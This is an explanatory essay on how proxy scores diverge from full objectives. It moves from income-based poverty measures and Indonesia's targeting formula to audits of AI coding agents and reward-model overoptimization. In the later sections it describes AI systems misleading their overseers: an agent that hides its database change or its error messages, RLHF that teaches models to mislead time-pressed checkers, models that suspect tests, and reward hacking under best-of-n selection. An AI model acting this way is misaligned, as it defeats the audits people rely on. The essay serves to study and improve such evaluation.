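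Two households that both earn 20 an hour illustrate the method. One spends 1,000 and does 60 hours of paid work and 60 hours of housework and childcare. The other spends 600 and does 40 hours of paid work and 80 at home. If the model ignores home production, the second household would need 399 more to be as well off as the first. If the model includes it, the second household could give up 776 and still be as well off as the first. In the American data, the amounts that would make households equally well off varied about 15% more when the model included home production. That increase largely disappears if people who do more at home mind the work less. So the two pairs of economists disagree mainly about what an hour at home produces, which time diaries don't record.

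### Public services

Some public services are close to the constant in Frazis and Stewart's calculation. A place at a state school costs about the same whatever the parents earn, so counting it at cost adds the same amount to the income of any two families with the same number of pupils. Adding a constant can change who counts as poor, even though it leaves households in the same order. Suppose the median income is 30, the poverty line is 60% of the median, or 18, and a household has 16. If public services worth 10 to everyone count as income, the median rises to 40 and the line to 24, but the household now has 26 and is no longer poor.

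Health care is different, since people who are old or ill use much more of it and often have low money incomes. Valuing it at cost would make N fall as M rises, but much of that relationship would come from the valuation method, as with the heart-attack patient. Valuing it as insurance, at what similar people would pay for coverage, avoids the worst of this distortion but requires estimating what they would pay.

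### Working conditions

In *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States* (2019), Maestas, Mullen and colleagues asked 1,815 American workers to make ten choices each between two imaginary jobs. The jobs had randomly chosen wages and usually differed in two other features, such as physical effort, paid leave or control over the schedule. If many people choose a job with more leave although it pays 10% less, the leave is worth at least that 10% to them. Moving from the worst set of conditions to the best was equivalent to a 56% pay rise, and ten days of paid leave alone was worth about 16%.

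Better-paid workers mostly had better conditions too. The share with opportunities for training rose from 61% in the lowest-paid fifth to 77% in the highest-paid fifth, and heavy physical work became rarer. Other conditions, including the pace of work, showed no clear pattern. In wages alone, the worker at the 90th percentile earned about 2.7 times as much as the median worker. When Maestas and colleagues added the value of conditions, the ratio rose to about 2.8, and the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile rose by about 10%. N therefore tends to rise with M here, and money understates the gaps. The values placed on conditions come from workers' answers about imaginary jobs, but workers who later gave up a desirable feature had on average valued it less than those who kept it.

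Comparisons between employers give mixed results. Sockin, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, found that American firms with 10% higher wages had 10.5% to 11% higher total compensation, including the value of working conditions. In *Firm Pay, Amenities, and Inequality*, Caldwell, Haegele and Heining (2026) had workers in Germany rank offers from real firms at randomly chosen wages. Better-paying firms were also more attractive in other ways, but this relationship nearly disappeared when larger firms were given more weight. So whether N is related to M can depend on whether each firm or each worker counts equally.

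Humlum, Rasmussen and Rose (2025), in *Firm Premia and Match Effects in Pay vs. Amenities*, found the opposite pattern in Denmark. They asked 20,000 people who had changed jobs what wage would persuade them to go back. On average, a move to a job with 10% higher pay came with a 5% loss in the value of everything else. If both figures are percentages of pay, the movers' overall gain was only half the rise in pay, which matches the slope in the second group of invented households. Better-paying firms offered more flexibility and perks, but also more stress, a faster pace and a higher risk of dismissal. These differences between firms accounted for only 0.7 points of the loss, and the rest came from the match between individual workers and jobs.

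The studies may disagree partly because they cover different countries and use different methods, but they also make different comparisons. A skilled worker can often get a job with both better pay and better conditions than an unskilled worker's, so N rises with M across workers. Someone choosing between two jobs they could get usually has to give up some pay for better conditions, or the reverse. People also seldom move to a job that is worse in both respects, and those who accept a pay cut are presumably getting something else in return. This selection alone would tend to make N fall as M rises among people who have moved.

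The same contrast appears when one household's income changes over time. In 1996 the US government made paid work a stricter condition of public assistance, and many single mothers took jobs. Dorn and Folbre cite the economists Bruce Meyer and James Sullivan, who studied single mothers in the lower half of the consumption distribution in the following years. Mothers in this group who valued an hour away from paid work at more than $3 were worse off than before the reform. An official comparing their earnings in 1993 and 2003 could easily have concluded that they were better off.

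### Countries

GDP per person has the same weakness as money income. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) compares it with a broader measure based on consumption, leisure, length of life and inequality. Jones and Klenow imagine someone who will live as a random person in some country, without knowing how rich they will be or how long they will live. The country's welfare is the fraction of American consumption at which this person would be indifferent between living in the United States and living there.

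In 2005, France had 67% of American GDP per person and 60% of American consumption per person. But the French lived about three years longer, worked 535 hours a year per person compared with 877 in the United States, and had more equal consumption. Each of these three differences raised French welfare by about ten percentage points of the American level, bringing it to 92%.

Across a broad range of countries, the correlation between GDP per person and welfare was 0.98, although in the 13 countries with the most detailed data the typical gap between the two was about 35%. The correlation can be this high despite large errors because welfare differs so much between countries. If r is the correlation, the part of welfare that GDP doesn't predict has a standard deviation √(1 − r²) times that of welfare, which is about a fifth if r is 0.98. Suppose one standard deviation in welfare is a factor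 of 4.5, or 1.5 in natural logarithms. A fifth of 1.5 is 0.3, which is a factor of about 1.35, so an error of 35% would be ordinary. An error of that size hardly matters when comparing France with a very poor country, but it is enough to turn a wide gap between France and the United States into a narrow one.

The errors also follow a pattern. Shorter lives reduced welfare by 15% to 50% in the developing countries that Jones and Klenow examined, so most of these countries were further behind the United States in welfare than in GDP. Western Europe was closer in welfare, at 85% of the US level, than in income, at 67%. An economist who knew where a country was could therefore predict some of what GDP leaves out.

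### When the best available measure is good enough

Hood defends income as arguably the best available measure of living standards, which is compatible with nearly all of this. But the best available measure can still be too inaccurate for a particular decision.

Money income works well for following inequality over time, as well as for comparing households that are far apart. Frazis and Stewart calculate that a 10% change in average home production changes their main measure of inequality by 2% to 3%, while a 10% change in how widely home production varies, or in its correlation with money income, changes the measure by less than 0.5%. A statistician can therefore get the trend about right by adding an up-to-date average for home production to everyone's income, without knowing how much each household produces.

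The defence is weaker for the level of inequality or poverty, because that level depends heavily on the size of the constant. A household at the 90th percentile had about four times the income of one at the 10th when home production was included, and nearly eight times when only money income was counted.

Money income is weakest as a proxy when an official has to decide individual cases close to a cut-off, because those households have similar money incomes, as in the band where the correlation fell to 0.45. It is also not much help in judging whether a particular person gained from a change that brought more money and less free time. In both cases the official could improve the decision with a few extra facts, such as hours of work and whether the household owns its home, without measuring full income.

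### The same question about AI scores

The qualities that an AI score omits may rise with it, fall with it or do neither. The evidence on pay suggests that this may depend on which systems one compares. A more capable coding agent may both pass more tests and write clearer code, just as a skilled worker gets better pay and better conditions. But if a company has one agent and a fixed amount of computing time per task, an agent that spends more time tidying code has less time to get another test to pass.

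Suppose a company runs three agents, each in a quick setting and a careful one, and an experienced programmer rates the readability of their code out of ten. The figures are invented.

| Agent | Setting | Tests passed | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Careful | 46% | 5 |
| Small | Quick | 54% | 3 |
| Medium | Careful | 61% | 6 |
| Medium | Quick | 69% | 4 |
| Large | Careful | 76% | 7 |
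| Large | Quick | 84% | 5 |

Across all six rows, the correlation between tests passed and readability is about +0.36, but each agent writes less readable code in the setting where it passes more tests. A customer choosing between agents in the same setting can take a higher score as a sign of more readable code. The overall correlation would mislead the engineer choosing a setting for the large agent, because there a higher score is a sign of less readable code.

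Comparing tasks gives yet another answer. An agent will probably pass the tests and write clean code on easy tasks, and do neither on hard ones. The two qualities would then be strongly correlated across a thousand tasks, but this wouldn't show whether agents with higher average scores write better code. To find that out, the company has to compare agents, and it may have only ten. With ten unrelated agents and no true relationship between score and code quality, chance would produce a correlation above 0.63 or below −0.63 about one time in twenty. Several versions of the same model provide even less evidence than ten unrelated agents, because they share most of their strengths and faults.

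The company can use the formula for the correlation only after deciding how much readability matters. Suppose readability and the test score are unrelated. If a typical difference in readability matters as much to the company as a typical difference in tests passed, the test score has a correlation of 0.71 with the two combined. The correlation is 0.89 if readability matters half as much, and 0.45 if it matters twice as much. A company that can't agree on a weight could at least calculate the correlation for the highest and lowest weights that anyone there would defend.

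These figures also change as agents improve. Once most agents pass nearly every test, their scores lie close together, like the money incomes in the narrow band. If their code still differs as much in readability, the score becomes a worse guide to which agent the company would prefer, even though each test works as before.

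## Checking the measure against a fuller one

The company can't calculate any of these correlations until somebody has rated the readability of at least some of the code. Rating all of it would cost too much, so the usual compromise is an audit, a fuller assessment of a sample of cases that the proxy has already scored.

The auditor first decides which cases the conclusion will cover, such as every change an agent made in March, and samples them at random. Picking the changes that customers complained about would make the agent look worse than it is, and picking short ones because they are quick to read would probably make it look better. The assessors should not know the proxy score or who produced the work. Giving some cases to two assessors shows how often they disagree. The auditor then estimates how often the proxy was wrong, with a margin of error, and records what the assessors could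 not see.

The last step matters because the fuller assessment is also a proxy. If the omitted component N has a part A that the assessors can judge and a part B that they can't, the audit compares M with M + A and provides no information about B.

### Guessing consumption from roofs and motorbikes

Many governments can't even use money income to decide who gets help, because most people who might qualify have no payslips. Some instead use a proxy means test, a formula that predicts a household's consumption from things an official can see. Indonesia's version had 49 indicators, including the type of roof, whether the family owned a motorbike and the education of the head of the household. Statisticians fitted the formula to earlier surveys that also recorded consumption, and officials then applied it to households whose consumption nobody had measured.

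Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, tested the formula in an experiment covering one neighbourhood in each of 640 Indonesian villages. A survey company first recorded the consumption of about nine households per neighbourhood, 5,756 in all. The government then gave a one-off payment of about $3 to roughly 30% of households, using the formula to choose the recipients in a random third of the villages. Alatas and colleagues counted a household as poor if its consumption per person was below about $2 a day, adjusted for local prices.

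The formula got 30% of households wrong. This was only slightly better than paying nobody, which would have got 35% wrong because about 35% of households were poor. A lottery with the same number of payments would have got about 43% wrong. The formula missed 52% of poor households and paid 18% of the others. Among the very poor, the poorer half of those below the line, it missed 48%.

Some of these errors may come from the survey itself, since a family can have an unusual month or forget what it bought. Alatas and colleagues point out that such noise makes any method look less accurate than it is, but affects every method equally. The comparison between methods is therefore more reliable than the error rate of any one of them.

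Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle (2018), in *A poor means test?*, used data from nine African countries to assess formulas of this kind. The standard formulas helped filter out people who were not poor, but excluded many who were.

This is partly because predicted consumption varies less than actual consumption. If a formula accounts for a share R² of the variance in consumption, the standard deviation of its predictions is √R² times that of actual consumption. The Indonesian formulas had an average R² of 0.48, which makes the ratio 0.69. If a fifth of households are poor and the logarithm of consumption is normally distributed, a formula with that ratio predicts consumption below the poverty line for only about 11% of households and misses about 63% of the poor.

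A government can reduce this error by paying the fifth of households with the lowest predictions, whatever those predictions are. It would then miss about 44% of the poor. Indonesia did something similar when it fixed the number of payments in each neighbourhood beforehand. Brown and colleagues found that methods designed around the poor generally did better than the standard formula. One such method is quantile regression, which can predict, for instance, the level of consumption that a fifth of similar households fall below, instead of their average consumption.

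### What the villagers were ranking

In another third of the Indonesian villages, the residents chose who would be paid. A facilitator hung up a string to rank households from poorest to best-off, then held up two cards, each naming a household. The residents decided which of the two was better off, then placed the remaining cards one at a time. Judged by consumption, their error rate was about three percentage points higher than the formula's.

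Alatas and colleagues found little evidence that favouritism or ignorance explained the meetings' errors, as measured by the consumption survey. They restricted half of the meetings to local leaders, and the error rate stayed the same. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to be paid under the meetings than under the formula. The villagers also knew their neighbours well enough that their private rankings of one another helped to predict consumption, even after allowing for everything in the formula. Tiredness may have played a small part, since the facilitators took the cards in random order and people at the meetings seem to have judged the first households more accurately than the last.

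The main reason seems to be that the villagers had a different idea of poverty. Among households with the same consumption per person, they ranked widows as poorer. They ranked large families as better off, presumably because people who live together can share things. They also ranked families with well-connected relatives as better off, perhaps because these families could expect help in a bad year. The table gives the average correlation of each method's ranking with three other rankings.

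| Ranking used as the check | Formula | Village meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Surveyed consumption | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The formula is more accurate by the measure in the first row, and the meetings are more accurate by the other two. The second row is weak evidence for the meetings, because neighbours at a meeting will naturally agree with what neighbours think. The third row is stronger evidence, since it uses each household's opinion of its own position. The doubt about whether a full objective exists therefore matters in practice, because an auditor has to choose the fuller measure, and a different choice can change which method looks more accurate.

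The choice mattered less for the poverty rate. When Alatas and colleagues simulated monthly payments of the size Indonesia had made nationally, poverty fell from 33.9% to 31.5% with the formula and to 32.0% with the meetings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the meetings produced 60% fewer complaints than the formula.

### When two measures disagree

Researchers in richer countries have checked money income against deprivation, which they measure by asking people whether they lack things such as a warm home or a regular meal with meat because they can't afford them. Perry collected the results in *The Mismatch Between Income Measures And Direct Outcome Measures Of Poverty*. In New Zealand, 17% of people were below an income line of 60% of the median. When researchers set the deprivation line so that it also picked out 17%, only 40% of the people below the income line were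 also counted as deprived. The overlap was 52% in Portugal and 32% in Germany. If income and deprivation were unrelated, New Zealand's overlap would be 17%, so income does carry some information about deprivation, though much less than its use in official poverty counts might suggest.

Perry's explanations include several forms of non-money income, such as public services, help from relatives and time for home production. They also include savings and costs that differ between families with the same income, such as those of a disability. But two measures can also disagree because one of them was recorded wrongly. Brewer and O'Dea (2012), in *Measuring living standards with income and consumption*, found that the British households with the lowest recorded incomes do not have the lowest spending. Living on savings during a bad year could explain this only for the minority that had any financial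 assets. British surveys also record far less in cash benefits than the government says it pays out. Brewer and O'Dea conclude that the surveys are probably missing income.

If so, part of the mismatch is unrecorded money income. Better records would fix that part, but not the part that comes from non-money income. An audit that produces only an error rate doesn't separate the two.

### Expert review of AI-written code

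METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, has twice audited automatic tests for code. Its *Research Update* (2025) describes the smaller audit. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects and passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes and judged that none could be added to the projects without revision.

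Only four of the 15 changes had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a change that had passed, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original developers took for the whole task. Faults other than code that didn't work were about as common in the changes that passed as in those that failed, as one would expect if N were unrelated to M. But four changes are weak evidence. If half of all passing changes were good enough, four rejections in a row would still happen about one time in sixteen.

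The second audit, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was larger and used better-qualified reviewers. PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a program, and the program's maintainers decide whether to merge them into the official version. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of 500 problems from real open-source projects. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They objected to poor style, damage elsewhere in the program, and sometimes code that didn't fix the problem.

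METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the AI acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On average, the adjusted rate was 24 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

Dividing by 0.68 assumes that the maintainers were as likely to reject a good change from a model as one from a person, and nobody knows whether they were. They may have recognised some of the old human changes. People had usually been able to revise their changes after comments, while each model had one attempt, and METR warns against reading the result as a limit on what the models could do. The tests overstate the models' success with or without the adjustment, but the size of the gap is less certain. METR's evidence that the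 gap was growing is weaker still, because the trend largely disappears when only the best model available at each date is compared. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Some benchmarks now include the fuller assessment. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes how the coding company had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading is meant to judge whether a change is good enough to merge, so it covers whether the change works, its style, its tests and whether it keeps to what was asked. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that an agent's change must pass hidden tests and satisfy a rubric, a list of criteria written by the maintainers.

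A rubric moves several items from the omitted component into the measured one, and developers can reuse it without consulting the maintainers again. But its writers haven't seen the change it will be used to judge, so it can penalise an agent only for faults they anticipated, which might include touching files outside the request. Developers could find other faults by showing maintainers a random sample of the changes the rubric accepted.

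### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also fail a correct change, for example because they require a particular error message that the task never mentioned. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI declared the benchmark no longer useful. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which makes scores too low, and some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, which makes scores too high. Both faults resemble the benefits missing from British surveys, because they are errors in the part that is measured.

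METR had found wrongful rejections to be less common. Its maintainers looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem. With only 27 problems, the true rate could be as high as about 19%.

Both findings can be right, because faulty tests account for a larger share of failures as models improve. If 25 of the 500 problems had tests that no correct solution could pass, those tests would explain at most a tenth of the failures of a model that failed 250 problems, but up to half for a model that failed 50. The models in METR's study failed between about a third and two thirds of their problems, so the low rate it found may not hold for stronger models.

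### From a hundred reviews to an estimate

In an invented example, a model attempts 1,000 tasks and passes the tests on 600. Experts review 100 of those passes, chosen at random, and accept 55. The estimated share of all tasks that the model both passed and did acceptably is

0.60 × 0.55 = 0.33

or 33%. A different hundred would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error, a typical size for this chance variation, is

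√(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.05

for the 55%. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 45% to 65% of the passes. Multiplying by 0.60 gives 27% to 39% of all tasks. If the company repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated in this way would contain the true figure. Reviewing 400 passes would at least halve the width, at four times the cost.

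The interval reflects only the chance involved in which changes the experts saw, not the experts' own mistakes, which can matter more. If they accepted only 68% of good changes, as METR's maintainers did, and never accepted a bad one, then about 81% of the passes would actually be good. That is 49% of all tasks, well outside the interval.

The audit also contains no information about the 400 tasks the model failed. If none of that work was acceptable, the share of acceptable work is 33%. If all of it was, the share is 73%. The company can narrow this range by reviewing some of the failures too. Suppose experts look at 50 of them at random and accept 5, or 10%. The estimate becomes

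0.60 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.37

with an interval of roughly 30% to 44%. A company that reviews only passes can find out that its tests are too lenient, but never that they are too strict.

### Faults the reviewers can't see

More reviews make an estimate more precise, but they don't correct it for a fault that no reviewer can see. In the O'Brien case, the agent might remove the apostrophes by running a single command on the customer database, then submit a small, tidy change to the report that passes the tests. An expert who reads only the submitted code would accept it, because nothing in it shows what happened to the records.

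Lang and colleagues analysed this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). The person in their model sees part of what an agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the agent by the outcome they expect. In one example, an agent installs software and hides the error messages. The person reasonably gives it a good rating, because a log without errors usually means that the installation worked. Lang and colleagues were concerned with training on such ratings, but an audit has the same limitation even if nobody trains on the result. They showed that knowing exactly what the person saw is sometimes enough to correct the ratings. In other cases, several objectives fit the ratings equally well, and collecting more ratings doesn't help.

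A shortage of time can have a similar effect. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers. The usual training on human approval did not make the answers more accurate, but it raised the share of wrong answers that people accepted by 24 percentage points for questions about a long text and by 18 points for programming problems.

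METR's maintainers also could not see everything. They could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. A maintainer who trusts those results has less reason to look for a crash the tests missed. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. No reviewer could observe how hard the code would be to maintain two years later.

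The consumption survey in Indonesia has the same weakness as a check on full income. If two families consume the same amount but one works twice as many hours to do so, a formula that gives them the same score agrees perfectly with the survey. Both the survey and the formula leave out free time, so their agreement is no evidence that free time doesn't matter.

A company can test its reviewers by planting known faults in the sample. If it hides 20 and the reviewers find 12, they are probably missing many others. This checks whether reviewers are too lenient, as METR's 47 human changes checked whether they were too strict, but it can only use faults that somebody has thought of.

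### Systems that suspect a test

Random sampling makes the tasks in an audit representative, but the subject may still behave differently from usual if it knows about the audit. A family that expects a payment to depend on its answers has a reason to hide a motorbike. Alatas and colleagues avoided this by finishing their consumption survey before any household heard of the payments, and the interviewers didn't know about the experiment either.

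Keeping an AI model unaware that it is being tested can be hard, because models sometimes write that a task looks like a test. A model that suspects a test may behave differently than it would in real use, so its results are a less certain guide to that behavior.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't prove that it would behave worse without that suspicion. But if it voiced suspicion in, say, 96 cases out of 100, the other four would be too few to show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Those four would probably also differ from the rest in ways that made them look less like a test.

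An auditor can instead sample ordinary jobs that the agent has already finished for customers. The agent then had no special sign that those jobs would be checked. But any harm has already happened, and finding rare behaviour takes a very large sample. An auditor who reviews 300 random jobs and finds nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence only that the rate of bad jobs is below about 1%. If a company's agents finish 100,000 jobs a month, nearly a thousand of them could still be bad.

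## Choosing the highest scorer

Audits are costly, so developers often choose by the proxy score alone. A chatbot can write 100 answers to a question, and a reward model can score them so that the user sees only the top one. Engineers call this best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of answers. A company does much the same when it releases the highest-scoring of ten versions of a model, or keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from a training run. In all these cases, the candidates already exist, and choosing among them doesn't change them.

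### The best of a hundred

Suppose 100 candidates have normally distributed scores with a variance of 1. On average, the highest score is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's expected lead on the full objective F is its lead in the score M times the slope of F on M, which depends on how the omitted component N varies with M. The table gives rounded figures for the winner's expected distance from the average candidate.

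| How N varies | Score (M) | Omitted component (N) | Full objective (F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to M | +2.5 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Unrelated to F | +3.5 | −1.8 | +1.8 |
| Falls by 1.5 for each unit of M | +2.5 | −3.8 | −1.3 |

If N is unrelated to M, choosing by M does not change N on average. A company that picks the agent with the most passed tests gets average readability, so the agent's whole lead in the score is a real gain.

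If N is unrelated to F, the score is the full objective plus noise. If F and N each have a variance of 1, the scores have a variance of 2. The top score is then higher than it would be without noise, but on average half of its lead over the mean score is noise. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

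Choosing directly by F would have gained 3.5 in the first row and 2.5 in the second. Choosing by score therefore achieves about 71% of the possible gain in both rows, which is also the correlation between M and F. With a pure omission, the developer can trust the size of the winner's lead, because the winner is as far ahead as its score suggests. With noise, it is only half as far ahead. If the noise was luck in a short test, a second test will reveal it, because the winner's score will drop to about 1.8. A second test won't help if the reward model has a lasting fault. For example, *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and that model would presumably score the same apology just as highly the second time.

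Choosing the highest scorer lowers F whenever N falls by more than one unit for each extra unit of M, as it does in the last row.

The unsystematic variation that Barr describes can therefore make money income unfair to individuals but still useful for selection. Even when N is unrelated to M, money income can rank one pair of households in four in the wrong order. That is a serious fault in a tax, because every household pays it. But a charity looking for one well-off donor among 100 households can ignore most of those mistakes, and it will do well on average by asking the household with the most money.

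### When a few errors are enormous

The first row of the table holds even if the distributions aren't normal, because a high score gives no information about N when N is unrelated to M. The noise case depends more on the shape of the distributions, because the error is part of the score and choosing the highest score therefore favors large positive errors.

If quality and error are both normally distributed, a very high score usually comes from some of each rather than a huge amount of either, because extreme values are so rare. The blog post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points out that a value at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 above it.

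Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors that don't thin out so quickly. An error X is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

Returns on shares are a familiar heavy-tailed quantity. Kwa and colleagues proved that, under slightly stronger conditions, if the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail, the average quality of candidates above a score threshold approaches the average of all candidates as the threshold rises. Nearly all the top scorers then rank highly because of one huge error. If the error is independent and its tail is light enough, average quality instead rises without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

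They call the bad outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. One reader of the blog post objected that ending up where you started is hardly a catastrophe. That seems a fair criticism of the name, although a company would still be unhappy to pay for 10,000 answers and get one of average quality.

A hypothetical reward model shows the mechanism. It scores each answer at its true quality, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, except for one answer in 1,000, which scores 20 regardless of quality.

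| Answers to choose from | Chance of a faulty score among them | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.2 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 13.8 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 20.0 | 0.0 |

The error has a fixed maximum size, so it isn't strictly heavy-tailed, but it acts like a heavy-tailed error for any number of answers a company could afford. The reward model orders about 999 in 1,000 pairs of answers correctly. It would be excellent for judging individual answers, but using it to choose the best of 10,000 is no better than choosing at random. By contrast, the charity's measure misordered many pairs but still identified a good candidate.

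### Why a penalty for straying may not help

Developers who train on a reward model often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model. They usually measure the distance by the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to give an answer than the original was, averaged over the new model's answers. They hope that a model that stays close to the original won't learn to give the answers that the reward model scores least accurately.

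Kwa and colleagues showed that this hope can fail if the scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³, so that one answer in a million scores above 100. If a new model gives such an answer to one question in a hundred and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of only 0.08. If it gives an answer scoring above 1,000 to one question in a thousand, the average rises by about as much and the divergence is only 0.013. With normally distributed scores of the same variance, that gain would take a divergence of about 1.5, more than a hundred times as much as in the second case. If the extreme scores are errors, the penalty has allowed a large rise in the score with no improvement in quality.

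This loophole is harder to exploit with best-of-n, since it would take about a billion answers to find one that scores above 1,000. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that for a broad class of heavy tails, the winner's score grows no faster than a power of log n. But this limits only the score, and quality can still fall as the score slowly rises.

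Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they tested. One of them, Starling 7B, gave 16,000 chatbot answers scores that looked roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for strings of text that Starling would score unusually highly. Using the best of these once in every hundred answers would have raised the average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. They could not search every string, so this is evidence about ordinary use and does not rule out heavy tails.

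Zhang and colleagues had to create heavy tails artificially, by raising the scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping their signs. When they trained a model on these scores with a KL penalty, a stronger reward model's ratings of its answers rose and then collapsed. But raising the scores to a power while keeping their signs doesn't change their order, so best-of-n would pick the same answers before and after. For selection, the shape of the score distribution matters less than the quality of the top-scoring answers.

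### A measured rise and fall

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They treated its "gold" score as the truth, used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then selected answers by a smaller model's score, or trained a language model to increase that score, and measured how the gold score changed.

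The gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β log d)

Here α describes how much the gold score gains at first, and β how strongly it turns down. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

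Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. For a similar gain, reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

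The gold score is itself a proxy, so the experiment could not detect harm to anything the 6-billion-parameter model left out. The experiment measured how far a small reward model can be trusted as a substitute for a larger one.

Gao and colleagues noticed that independent, normal noise could not explain the fall in quality, because quality would then keep rising with the score. Heavy tails could explain it, but Kwa and colleagues found none in the reward models they tested. They suggest instead that errors depend on quality. Gao and colleagues similarly suggested that strong selection favors answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after an answer has become tedious.

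Even normally distributed errors can do this if they are larger for bad answers. Suppose half of all answers are good, with scores that average 1 and have a standard deviation of 1. The rest are bad, with scores that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 2. A good answer outscores a bad one about two times in three. But half of the answers scoring above 2 are bad, as are three quarters of those above 3 and more than 99% of those above 5. Someone who picked the highest scorer from enough answers would almost always get a bad one.

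### What newer tests have found

The effect of choosing the highest scorer depends heavily on the reward model. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) had a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, write 8,192 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, then chose the answer that a reward model scored highest. Compared with no selection, accuracy was 5.6% lower with a reward model of 1.4 billion parameters and 13.1% higher with one of 7 billion. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall on the same set of problems.

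Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, C, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached for any n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly with √(log C), so each tenfold increase in comparisons added a little less than the one before. The expected maximum of many normal draws grows in the same way with the number of draws, which suggests that selecting answers is much like picking the best of them with noisy feedback. The evidence for the exact formula is weaker, because a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. A developer reaches the peak only by stopping at the right n, which Aouad and colleagues could find because they had the gold scores.

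*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 reward models on five kinds of task, using 32 answers to each question and checking whether each answer was correct. In 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers were worse than average. All six involved short programming problems. With one reward model, correctness was highest when choosing the best of two answers and 5.9 percentage points lower when choosing from 32. With three others, any selection lowered correctness, and choosing from 32 answers lowered it by between 7.6 and 17.1 points. One of these three had 340 billion parameters, so using a large reward model does not guarantee that selection will help.

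Gui and colleagues also tested four reward models on mathematics with up to 256 answers per question. They found no clear fall when the reward model was given both the question and the answer. This finding and the results at 8,192 answers suggest that choosing among tens or hundreds of answers is usually safe with a decent reward model, at least on mathematics, but that weak reward models and very large n need more care. However, the data on 13 reward models came from a collection published in 2024, and newer reward models may behave differently.

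The invented reward model with the faulty scores ranked nearly every pair of answers correctly but still failed among the highest-scoring ones. Ordinary ranking accuracy seems to be a better guide to real reward models. In the 65 combinations, it predicted where limiting n would help almost as well as a direct check of the top scores did.

### Noticing trouble

If audited quality levels off or falls while the score keeps climbing, that is a warning sign. A score that rises faster than quality isn't a sign of trouble by itself, because ordinary noise causes this even when selection is still improving quality.

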